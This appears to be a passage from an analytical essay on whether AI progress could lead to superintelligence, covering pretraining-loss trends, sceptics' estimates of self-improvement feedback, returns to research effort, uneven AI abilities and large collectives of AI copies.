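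Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

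Again, AI may not be the main cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the problems let the company use a lot of computing power that it couldn't use before. On this account, the results of ordinary human research arrived late and all together. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation has to do better. gw's explanation fits the timing well and predicts that the fall will slow once OpenAI has caught up.

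The two companies' figures show that AI can contribute to its own development before it matches people at everything. They don't show that this contribution is enough to sustain further improvement. In the models in this section, that requires research to keep speeding up as the systems improve, and a single doubling of speed doesn't meet that condition.

### The sceptics' numbers

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If we read this as a ratio in the earlier table, each gain now produces a further gain only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large, so self-improvement adds 11% to 25% to what people achieve. Naam argues that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources.

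Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, which is hard to maintain after the figures METR and OpenAI published in November. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, since a one-off speed-up is compatible with a weak loop. Naam admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, replied in an introduction that the case rests on many assumptions. He added that whether Naam is right may not matter much in practice, because AI is improving quickly enough to look "godlike" by 2040. Smith has since grown more doubtful that the explosion is the right thing to argue about (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

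The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that the idea that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Chalmers, haven't supported. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

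This is strong evidence that β is above 0, but the comparison with λ is what matters. Density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. A self-sustaining loop needs only one doubling of output for each doubling of research effort, so by this measure chips easily exceeded the threshold, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. The comparison leaves out the rising cost of factories, which research alone can't pay for.

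Returns to research effort may be lower for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) tried several ways of measuring these returns in *Estimating Idea Production*. For the chess program Stockfish, they estimated that doubling research effort brought only about 0.8 of a doubling in efficiency. At that rate, a chess program that did its own research would improve more and more slowly. But 0.8 is close to 1, the data are noisy, and one chess program is a poor proxy for all of AI.

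Erdil and others also stress that research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. A million automated scientists sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. The two METR economists list this among several possible bottlenecks, along with shortages of data and of computing power for training. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and the whole argument depends on that number.

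### Far ahead in some fields, behind in others

AI's uneven abilities complicate the passage claim. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it is totally wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. An ordinary new employee learns how a company does things within a few months, and the models of 2026 are poor at this.

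AI has far surpassed experts in some fields without first reaching an ordinary person's level in others. Whether it could far exceed people overall while still trailing them in some fields depends on how we measure overall ability. Suppose people score 10 in each of ten fields, and a machine scores 100 in nine and 5 in the tenth. Its average is 90.5, about nine times the human score. If we judged it by its weakest field instead, it would be only half as good as a person.

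The claim that an AI must pass through the human level to become superintelligent is true by definition on the second measure. A superintelligence, as defined here, far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it must pass the human level in most fields at some point. It need not do so in every field, or in all of them at the same time.

Weakness in even a small field can have large effects. An AI that is strong in most fields but weak at learning from experience might do badly at any long project, including AI research. Benchmarks could hide this weakness. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software and computer tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. Even if the time horizon became infinite, the AI might still be bad at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, because the tasks don't test those abilities.

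Because AI progress is uneven, a machine could be far ahead of a typical person in most important fields by the time it catches up in its weakest one. There might never be a machine with roughly human abilities in every field, and the time between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence could be short, even without self-improvement.

### Many copies of a human-level system

Human-level AI could also lead to superintelligence without any individual system improving. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive improvement. They use three trends to estimate how many copies could run. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these multiply capacity by about 11 each year,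 which they round down to ten. If this continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

The estimate doesn't depend entirely on spending. Even if spending stayed flat, the researchers think improvements in hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. But more advanced systems might need much more computing, and companies could use the extra capacity for research instead of running copies of the AI.

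In the DeepMind test, a superintelligence must outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts and work about ten times as fast. If work divided perfectly, matching 10,000 experts at ten times their speed would take 100,000 expert-level copies. The growth equation suggests it would take more, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 0.5, going ten times as fast would require 100 times as many workers, or a million copies. But 10,000 copies would be enough if each thought ten times as fast as a person, because speeding up workers doesn't add anyone new to coordinate with.

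These copies would have to be at expert level, which is well above the level of a typical person. A million people who had never studied mathematics couldn't prove a difficult theorem by dividing the work. But unlike with people, once one digital worker has learned a skill, its developers can copy that skill to all the others. A collective could then contain experts in everything, provided each system could become an expert in something. Patel thinks current models lack this ability to learn, among other things.

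Copies may also share their mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With 101 identical copies that reason in the same way, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Developers would have to deliberately make the copies' errors more independent, for example by training them differently or giving them different information.

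Some tasks are hard to divide among many workers. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them. Kasparov won, but called it one of the hardest games of his life. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, yet lost to one person. Checking a large program for flaws is much easier to share, because thousands of workers can each read a different part. A collective of human-level systems would probably be superintelligent first at work of that kind, and might stay closer to the level of its best member at tasks that require one mind to consider everything at once.
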